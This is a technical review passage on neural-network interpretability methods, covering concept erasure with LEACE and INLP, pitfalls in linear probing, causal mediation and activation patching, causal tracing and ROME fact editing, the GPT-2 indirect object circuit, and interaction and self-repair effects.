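*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a property in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. It rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. A linear score's average over a class equals the score of that class's average activation, so when the average activations are equal, the average scores are too. Equal average activations are also equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels.

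The formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^+ P\, W (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the property, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property and an invertible covariance matrix, this reduces to

$$r(h) = h - a\,\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

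with $w$ the least-squares weights and $a$ the pattern. LEACE uses the weights to measure how much of the property is present, and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

In the toy network, the erasure subtracts $(1, \tfrac12, 1)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$ from the second layer. This changes $h_1$ from $x_1 + x_2$ to $x_1 + \tfrac12$, so $x_1$ is preserved. Before the erasure, the average output is ½ with $x_2$ off and 1 with it on. Afterwards, it is ¾ in both cases. The test correctly detects that the network uses $x_2$ in this layer.

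Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with visible words in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activation of all other labels to the average activation of that label. Each cell shows BERT's accuracy in percent after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, BERT's accuracy was 94.1%.

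| Method | Dependency roles | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so this result gave no evidence that BERT uses them. INLP applied 779 and 765 projections for these properties, and deleting that many random directions left almost none of BERT's 768 dimensions. The other two methods deleted at most 45 directions, and their targeted deletions always did more harm than random ones. This is good evidence that BERT's output step uses all three properties.

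The size of the effect still depends on the erasure method. *LEACE* also reports concept scrubbing, which erases a property from every layer so that later layers can't rebuild it. The procedure fits the eraser to the first layer, recomputes the next layer from the erased activations, and repeats this through the last layer. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An earlier method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, while random deletion left it at 0.69. The method can also change which layer matters most. In BERT, erasing parts of speech from a single layer did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

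Erasing all linear information may still leave the property readable nonlinearly, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erased activations with nonlinear predictors. In the toy network after LEACE, the output is ¾ when $x_2$ is on and either ¼ or 1¼ when it is off, so the output still determines $x_2$. A model that performs as well after linear erasure as before may be using the property nonlinearly.

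Even when deleting a direction harms performance, this also doesn't show that the direction controls the output by itself. Ding and Zhang found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that distinguishes a causal question from its reverse. Deleting it removed 96% of the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two questions, while LEACE removed 22%. But changing only the activation's value along this direction barely affected the yes-or-no answers. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), erasure measures the effect of losing information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

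### A probe that decodes well and changes nothing

The method used to fit a probe can also determine whether it finds a direction that the network uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without its penalty.

Their derivation describes activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. This lets us find the weight for each direction separately. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction and $f_j$ the quantity to predict, both with their averages subtracted. For this direction alone, the ridge objective from the previous section becomes

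$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to 0 gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_j z_j f_j}{\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma_z^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between $z$ and $f$, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance along the direction. Without a penalty, the weight is covariance divided by variance.

Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance won't be exactly 0, but typically about $\sigma_z \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$. Dividing by $\sigma_z^2$ gives a weight of about

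$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z \sqrt{n}}$$

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter, meaning that activations vary less along it. With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f = 1$, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets a typical weight of about 11. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the target gets only 0.25. A penalty of 10,000 lowers the first weight to about 0.00001 and the second only to 0.19.

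To find out whether this matters in practice, Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", and fitted probes for the person's birth year at layer 8. They then tested each probe's direction with pairs of people. Given a unit vector $v$, they replaced one person's value along $v$ with the other's:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\, v$$

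If the model uses this direction for birth years, it should predict a decade near the 1980s when the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the predicted decade and the source person's birth decade, with decades numbered from 0 to 9.

For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues that learns $v$ directly from such swaps. It starts with a random direction, makes the swap, measures the intervention loss, and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. For quantities that need several directions, it learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. DAS does not train $v$ to decode the target, so it provides a reference direction chosen only for its effect on the output.

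| Direction in Llama-2-7B | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe decoded best on the data used to fit it, but its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe worked almost as well as DAS, and its direction was similar. The angle between them was 26.3°, which is small for methods with different objectives, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. The ridge probe gave little weight to the top principal component, the direction along which activations varied most (variance 25,570).

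An ordinary test on unseen data would have identified the bad probe here. When the researchers held out a fifth of the prompts, the bad probe's decoding loss was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28.

That safeguard failed in their other experiment, on a toy four-layer transformer that predicts symbols generated by a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the transformer must track the probability of each state, and one can calculate the correct prediction exactly from these probabilities. The unpenalised probe recovered the probabilities with a loss of 0.00043 on held-out sequences, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the unpenalised probe. Yet steering the network along that probe's directions had almost no effect, while steering along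 the ridge probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as it should.

Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation for the toy transformer, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols and the unpenalised probe was still inert. Emneby and colleagues don't settle where the small covariances come from. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Such a small variance is probably rounding error, so the extreme result may be partly a numerical artefact, but this did not show in the decoding scores.

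They chose the penalty by its intervention loss and recommend that others do the same. This makes the ridge result less surprising, although they compared only about a dozen penalties and fitted each probe without interventions. The success is also partial, since an intervention loss of 6.4 means that even DAS typically misses the source person's decade by about 2.5. The swaps use only naturally occurring values, so they barely move an activation along a quiet direction. A much larger push might have had some effect, but unnatural values can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The study covers only one language model, and its theory applies to regression on continuous quantities, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers.

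### Used but hard to decode

A network can also use information that a linear probe can't read. If we change the toy network's output to $h_1 - 2h_2$, it computes whether exactly one input is on. No linear probe can read this from the first layer's copies $A$ and $B$, as the previous section showed, but switching either copy between 0 and 1 always flips the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report a similar mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten shapes in a picture. The model has a token for each patch of the picture and a separate classification token that supplies the answer. The researchers ran it on one picture with shapes A and B and another with only A. When they copied the activation of A's token in the middle layers from the first run into the second, the predicted count changed from 1 to 2. A looks the same in both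 pictures, so its token must have contained information about the rest of the picture. Yet linear probes on such tokens predicted the count poorly in these layers.

In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer. At the last layer they cannot affect it, because no attention step remains to carry their contents to the classification token, so they are in the same position as $h_3$. In the middle layers, probes read the count from the classification token with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention keeps writing new information into it until then.

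The middle-layer result is partly due to a difference between the two tests. The probe had to give the exact count out of ten, while the replacement only had to turn a 1 into a 2. In a picture with three shapes, copying one shape's token raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token probably carried a rough signal instead of an exact count. Huang and Chang also tested only one small model, on artificial pictures.

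The direction with the strongest effect under intervention can be hard to decode from, even when the activation as a whole is easy to decode. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested how well single directions in Qwen3-VL-8B distinguish navigation problems from logic problems. At layer 8, a probe on the full activation had 100% accuracy, and random directions averaged 82.5%. The direction with the strongest effect under intervention reached only 54.0%, so a search for the most decodable direction would have missed it.

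## Causal mediation: replacing internal activations

The birth-year experiment with Llama-2-7B copied a value from a run about one person into a run about another. Such replacements are a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Comparing treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including its effect through aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to remove the side effect needs to know how much of the benefit would remain without it.

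### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $a$ be treatment, $a'$ no treatment, and $M(a)$ the amount of aspirin a patient takes under treatment. Then $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the outcome for a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. $Y(a)$ is short for $Y(a, M(a))$. The total effect is

$$\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

and it splits into an indirect effect through the mediator and a direct effect that bypasses it:

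$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')}_{\text{direct}}$$

One can also measure the indirect effect from the other side, by withholding the drug and giving the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. In a network, $a$ is the clean input and $a'$ the corrupted one. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising, and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising:

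$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \quad \text{(noising)}$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \quad \text{(denoising)}$$

Authors use different names for these effects. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the denoising quantity. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows VanderWeele, who uses NIE for the noising quantity and "pure indirect effect" (PIE) for the denoising quantity. The word "pure" comes from Robins and Greenland, who defined a pure direct effect in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition and renamed the effect "natural". From here on, NIE and PIE have VanderWeele's meanings.

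The NIE and PIE can differ, and the difference is the interaction between treatment and mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The NIE is 1 because taking the aspirin away from the treated patient prevents recovery, while the PIE is 0 because aspirin without the drug has no effect.

### What changes when the system is a network

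Nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the treatment, because the same person can't be in both groups. Researchers can estimate averages over a population, but only by assuming, among other things, that they have accounted for everything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Severe illness, for instance, might lead patients to take more aspirin and also slow their recovery.

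Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models avoid the first problem, because researchers can run the same sentence under any intervention. Confounding isn't a problem either, because the researcher sets the activation to an exact value and nothing unmeasured can influence that choice. Researchers can therefore calculate the effect for a given pair of prompts rather than estimate it, though generalising to other prompts still involves uncertainty.

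The usual procedure, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts of equal length with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one.
2. Run the model on both prompts. Store the activations, and record the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" each time.
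3. Run one prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its stored value from the other prompt. Let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Record how much the logit difference changes. Repeat for every component of interest, and average over many pairs.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and inserting one clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 0.5. The PIE is then 3.5, half of the total effect of 7. Researchers often report this fraction, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

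In the toy network, take (1,1) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one. The output is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the total effect is 1. The second layer's values are $(2, 1, 1)$ in the clean run and $(0, 0, 0)$ in the corrupted run. Noising one unit at a time gives

$$\text{NIE}(h_1) = 1 - (0 - 1) = 2$$

$$\text{NIE}(h_2) = 1 - (2 - 0) = -1$$

$$\text{NIE}(h_3) = 1 - (2 - 1) = 0$$

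The effect of $h_2$ is negative because this unit lowers the output. The effect of $h_3$ is 0, although a probe can read $x_2$ from it perfectly. The three effects sum to the total effect, and denoising gives the same three numbers, because the output is a linear function of these units. Neither result is guaranteed when nonlinear layers follow the component.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to gender stereotypes in the language model GPT-2. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". For this prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional increase in this ratio, which was 92.6.

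They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set neurons at that word to their values from the "man" run. With the edited prompt as $a$, this measures the PIE. In the small version of GPT-2, replacing the values of 4% of the neurons had as much effect as replacing them all, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This early location is unsurprising, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as editing the prompt.

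Their experiment on attention is more informative. It used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (about the nurse) or "was screaming" (about the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and transferred the attention weights of individual heads between the runs. Ten of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. In a model with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in this way. The other 134 heads may still matter, because many heads reduced the effect. Ten strong heads can therefore match the total while the increases and decreases from the others partly cancel out.

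### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising they called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, rather than changing the subject to another landmark. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.

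Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in the final layers at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from there. The new finding was a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

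Meng and colleagues then tested whether the restored information worked through the MLP blocks. They again restored a clean vector at the subject's last token, but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors restored in low layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. This pattern did not appear when they froze attention outputs instead. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

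Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, repeated causal tracing on SpiritLM, which extends the text model Llama 2 to speech. The traces were almost identical to those of Llama 2 for written prompts. The effects were much weaker and more spread out when the same facts were presented in synthetic speech, though some remained around the subject. This is only tentative evidence that the model recalls facts differently from speech. The researchers had to work out which audio tokens belonged to a spoken subject in order to corrupt it, and they can't rule out that this matching or the noise weakened the signal.

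### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how a model's important components work together, as well as locate them. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

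The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

Ordinary patching of a head measures its influence by every route, including its effect on later heads. To find out which head supplies information to which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only the connection between a sender and a receiver:

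1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, but hold all other heads at their clean outputs. The change can then reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. Record the receiver's new input.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and recompute everything after it. Measure the change in the logit difference.

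Pearl had described such path-specific effects in 2001. The idea is to fix selected inputs of each function, rather than fix a whole variable.

Path patching can reveal effects along separate paths that cancel when a value is replaced everywhere. In the toy network at (1,1), replacing $B$ with its value at (0,0) everywhere leaves the output at 1, so $B$ seems to have no effect. If only $h_1$ receives the changed $B$, then $h_1$ falls from 2 to 1 and the output falls to 0, an effect of 1. If only $h_2$ receives it, $h_2$ falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises to 2, an effect of −1.

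Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Path patching to the logits identified three heads that strongly favoured the correct name and two that worked against it. Patching the paths into the three helpful heads' queries, which determine where they attend, identified four more heads. Continuing in this way, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. The table describes their roles in the example sentence:

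| Group | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Pass on information about "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Give the same signal by another route |
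| S-inhibition heads | The last token | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The last token | Mostly "Mary" | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | The last token | Mostly "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The last token | Varies | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

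Evidence other than patching also supports the roles assigned to the heads. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But the account is incomplete, because removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model could leave their logit differences far apart. A search for sets of heads with this effect found gaps of up to 3.09. They also left the MLP blocks intact, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are disabled.

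If the model uses repetition to rule out a name, as the circuit suggests, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the role of repetition, though not for the role of each of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such examples without the circuit.

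### The prompts and the metric define the question

A mediated effect explains the difference between two runs, so it depends on both. In the toy network, suppose the corrupted input is (1,0) instead of (0,0). The effects of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ at (1,1) are then 1, −1 and 0, and the total effect is 0. The effect of $h_1$ has halved, although the clean run is the same, because the two inputs now differ only in $x_2$.

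Zhang and Nanda found that this choice changes conclusions about real models. They repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, first adding noise to the subject and then replacing it with another subject. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16, much like the original result, while swapping subjects produced a much weaker peak. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They don't conclude that the earlier peak was an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper result.

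Swaps and noise may give different results partly because a swap preserves whatever the two subjects have in common. If both are famous European landmarks, components that respond to famous European landmarks behave alike in both runs, so replacing their activations has no effect. Noise removes this shared information too. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because noise creates inputs unlike those the model normally receives and may disrupt its usual mechanisms. In the indirect object task, noise made one duplicate token head appear harmful, although other evidence suggests it helps.

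They also found that patching heads one at a time missed much of the known circuit. Measured by logit difference, it detected only one of the three name movers with either form of corruption. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, so an undetected head could still have had an effect.

Prompt pairs can separate properties that usually occur together. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to continue patterns in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). They compared sequences like "cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog", which follow different rules but end in the same token, so an effect of patching at the last token must come from its role in the pattern rather than its identity.

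In existing language models, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used pairs with different rules but the same answer to identify heads that carry the rule. On the same task, it used pairs with the same rule but different answers to identify heads that retrieve the answer. Gemma 2-2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. To test what the additional examples contribute, Wessel copied the circuit's activations from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, which raised accuracy to 88%.

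Part of that gain may come from copying an almost finished answer, since patching the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. A better test patched only the rule-carrying heads that act at the end of the prompt, using activations from a prompt with entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 60% to 83%, the same as with matching tokens. In Gemma, the gain was only 69% as large as with matching tokens. The evidence that these heads carry an abstract rule is therefore strong for Llama and partial for Gemma.

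The choice of output metric also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda warn that measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer. Suppose only two answers are possible and the corrupted run gives the right one a probability of 2%. A patch that raises the logit difference by 2 increases this to about 13%, while a patch that lowers it by 2 reduces it to about 0.3%. Both patches change the logit difference by the same amount, but the first changes the probability by 11 points and the second by less than 2. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference.

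The logit difference also misses heads that make a name more likely without favouring either one, because they raise both logits equally and so score 0. In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, but its average probability for the right name is only 49%. An explanation of why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" therefore doesn't fully explain why it outputs "Mary".

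### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by editing the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that converts a key $k$, the block's neuron activations, into a value $v$, its output. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they average the neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" over several texts to get a key $k_*$. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

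$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which neuron activations occur together in ordinary text. The new matrix satisfies $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ and otherwise disturbs the stored associations as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

A high success rate in editing is weak evidence of where a fact was stored before the edit. Meng and colleagues took their editing results as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6% on the same measure. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the fact. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the locations found by causal tracing do not predict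 where editing works.

Tracing measures an activation's effect under the existing weights, but the result of an edit depends on what the network can do after those weights change. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the only second-layer unit with no traced effect on the output. But if we change its output weight from 0 to −1, the network computes $h_1 - h_2 - h_3$, which is 1 only when $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off. This changes two of the network's four answers. Anyone editing a model should therefore compare edits at several layers instead of relying on the trace to choose one.

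## Interaction, backup and unnatural activations

The effect of replacing one activation depends on the rest of the network as well as on that component. In the toy network, the clean input is again (1,1) and the corrupted input (0,0), but the patched activation is now $A$, the first layer's copy of $x_1$. Noising sets $A$ to 0 and leaves $B$ at 1, so the output stays at 1 and the NIE is 0. Denoising sets $A$ to 1 and leaves $B$ at 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and the PIE is 1.

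Both results are correct. $A$ is enough to turn the output on, but the output doesn't need $A$ while $B$ is on. The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

For $A$ this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. INT is negative when the component matters less with the rest of the network in its clean state, and positive when it matters more. If the output required both inputs, INT would be +1, as for Pearl's patient who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin.

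The total effect then has three parts:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of everything that bypasses the component. For $A$, the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

### When the interaction vanishes

In a transformer, every component has a bypass, because the residual stream also carries the outputs of other components. Let $\Psi$ be the function that later layers compute from the stream. Changing the input from corrupted to clean moves the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth $\Psi$,

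$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. The NIE is the effect of moving the component while the bypass is clean, and the PIE is the same effect while the bypass is corrupted. Their difference is therefore how much the slope in one direction changes as the stream moves in the other, which is what a second derivative measures. For example, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$, and let the component and the bypass each go from 0 to 1. The NIE is $4 - 1 = 3$, the PIE is $1 - 0 = 1$, and INT is 2, the second derivative of $z^2$.

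The second derivatives of an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) are zero, so INT is zero however far the activations move. This is why noising and denoising agreed for $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Two ReLUs lie between $A$ and the output, so this result doesn't apply to $A$. INT is also small when the two prompts produce similar activations, which explains why Vig and colleagues found the two effects nearly equal for attention heads when they changed only a pronoun.

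To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their average NIE and again by their average PIE. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical:

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
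| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | The profession changes to a gendered word | 0.603 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

Choosing more similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it can hide the mechanism under study. If the two names are swapped, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so the activations of heads that detect repetition differ little between the two prompts. The NIE ranking then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, even the one that ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

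A method for finding circuits can do well on artificial test models without having to account for interaction. Researchers evaluate these methods on models made with Tracr, a program that compiles a written algorithm into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs.

### What each ranking misses

The indirect object circuit is a good place to study interaction because Wang and colleagues had already identified the roles of its heads, partly by disabling whole groups of heads. These are the averages for six of its heads over 1,000 prompt pairs. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and each rank is out of 144.

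| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

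Noising, the more common procedure, underrates heads whose function other heads can also perform. L9H9 has the largest PIE, but noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Noising L9H6 improves the model's performance, so this name mover ranks among the most harmful heads by NIE. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank 4–12 by PIE but 15–128 by NIE.

Denoising misses heads that depend on others. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, L5H5, ranks that high by PIE. Restoring one of these heads has little effect while the heads it works with still have their activations from a prompt with three different names.

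Groups of components also interact, so individual scores don't predict the effect of removing several at once. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads favour the correct name, and replacing them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit disabled, they favour the wrong name, and replacing them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

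The same difficulty affects single neurons. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used gradients to pick the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that should most help it translate English into French. Changing some of these neurons individually lowered the correct word's logit. In pairs from different layers, the best intervention strength also differed between the two neurons.

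Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT as a finding instead of trying to eliminate it. A value near 0 means noising and denoising agree. A large value indicates that a conclusion depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign is a clue to the component's role. Reporting INT takes only one additional run per component for each pair of prompts.

The sign of INT is only a clue, though. The four backup heads most similar to name movers all have a negative INT, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers work. Another backup head, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, yet its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are disabled. Finding out which heads compensate for which still requires disabling them together. The heads' roles were already known in this case, and INT would be harder to interpret in a circuit with less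 distinct groups of heads.

### Self-repair

Some interaction comes from later components that change their behaviour when an earlier one is missing. In the toy network, setting $A$ to 0 at (1,1) causes $h_2$ to stop subtracting 1, which makes up for the fall in $h_1$.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution, which is its own term in the sum that makes up the logit. In most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of their input from the ablated layer.

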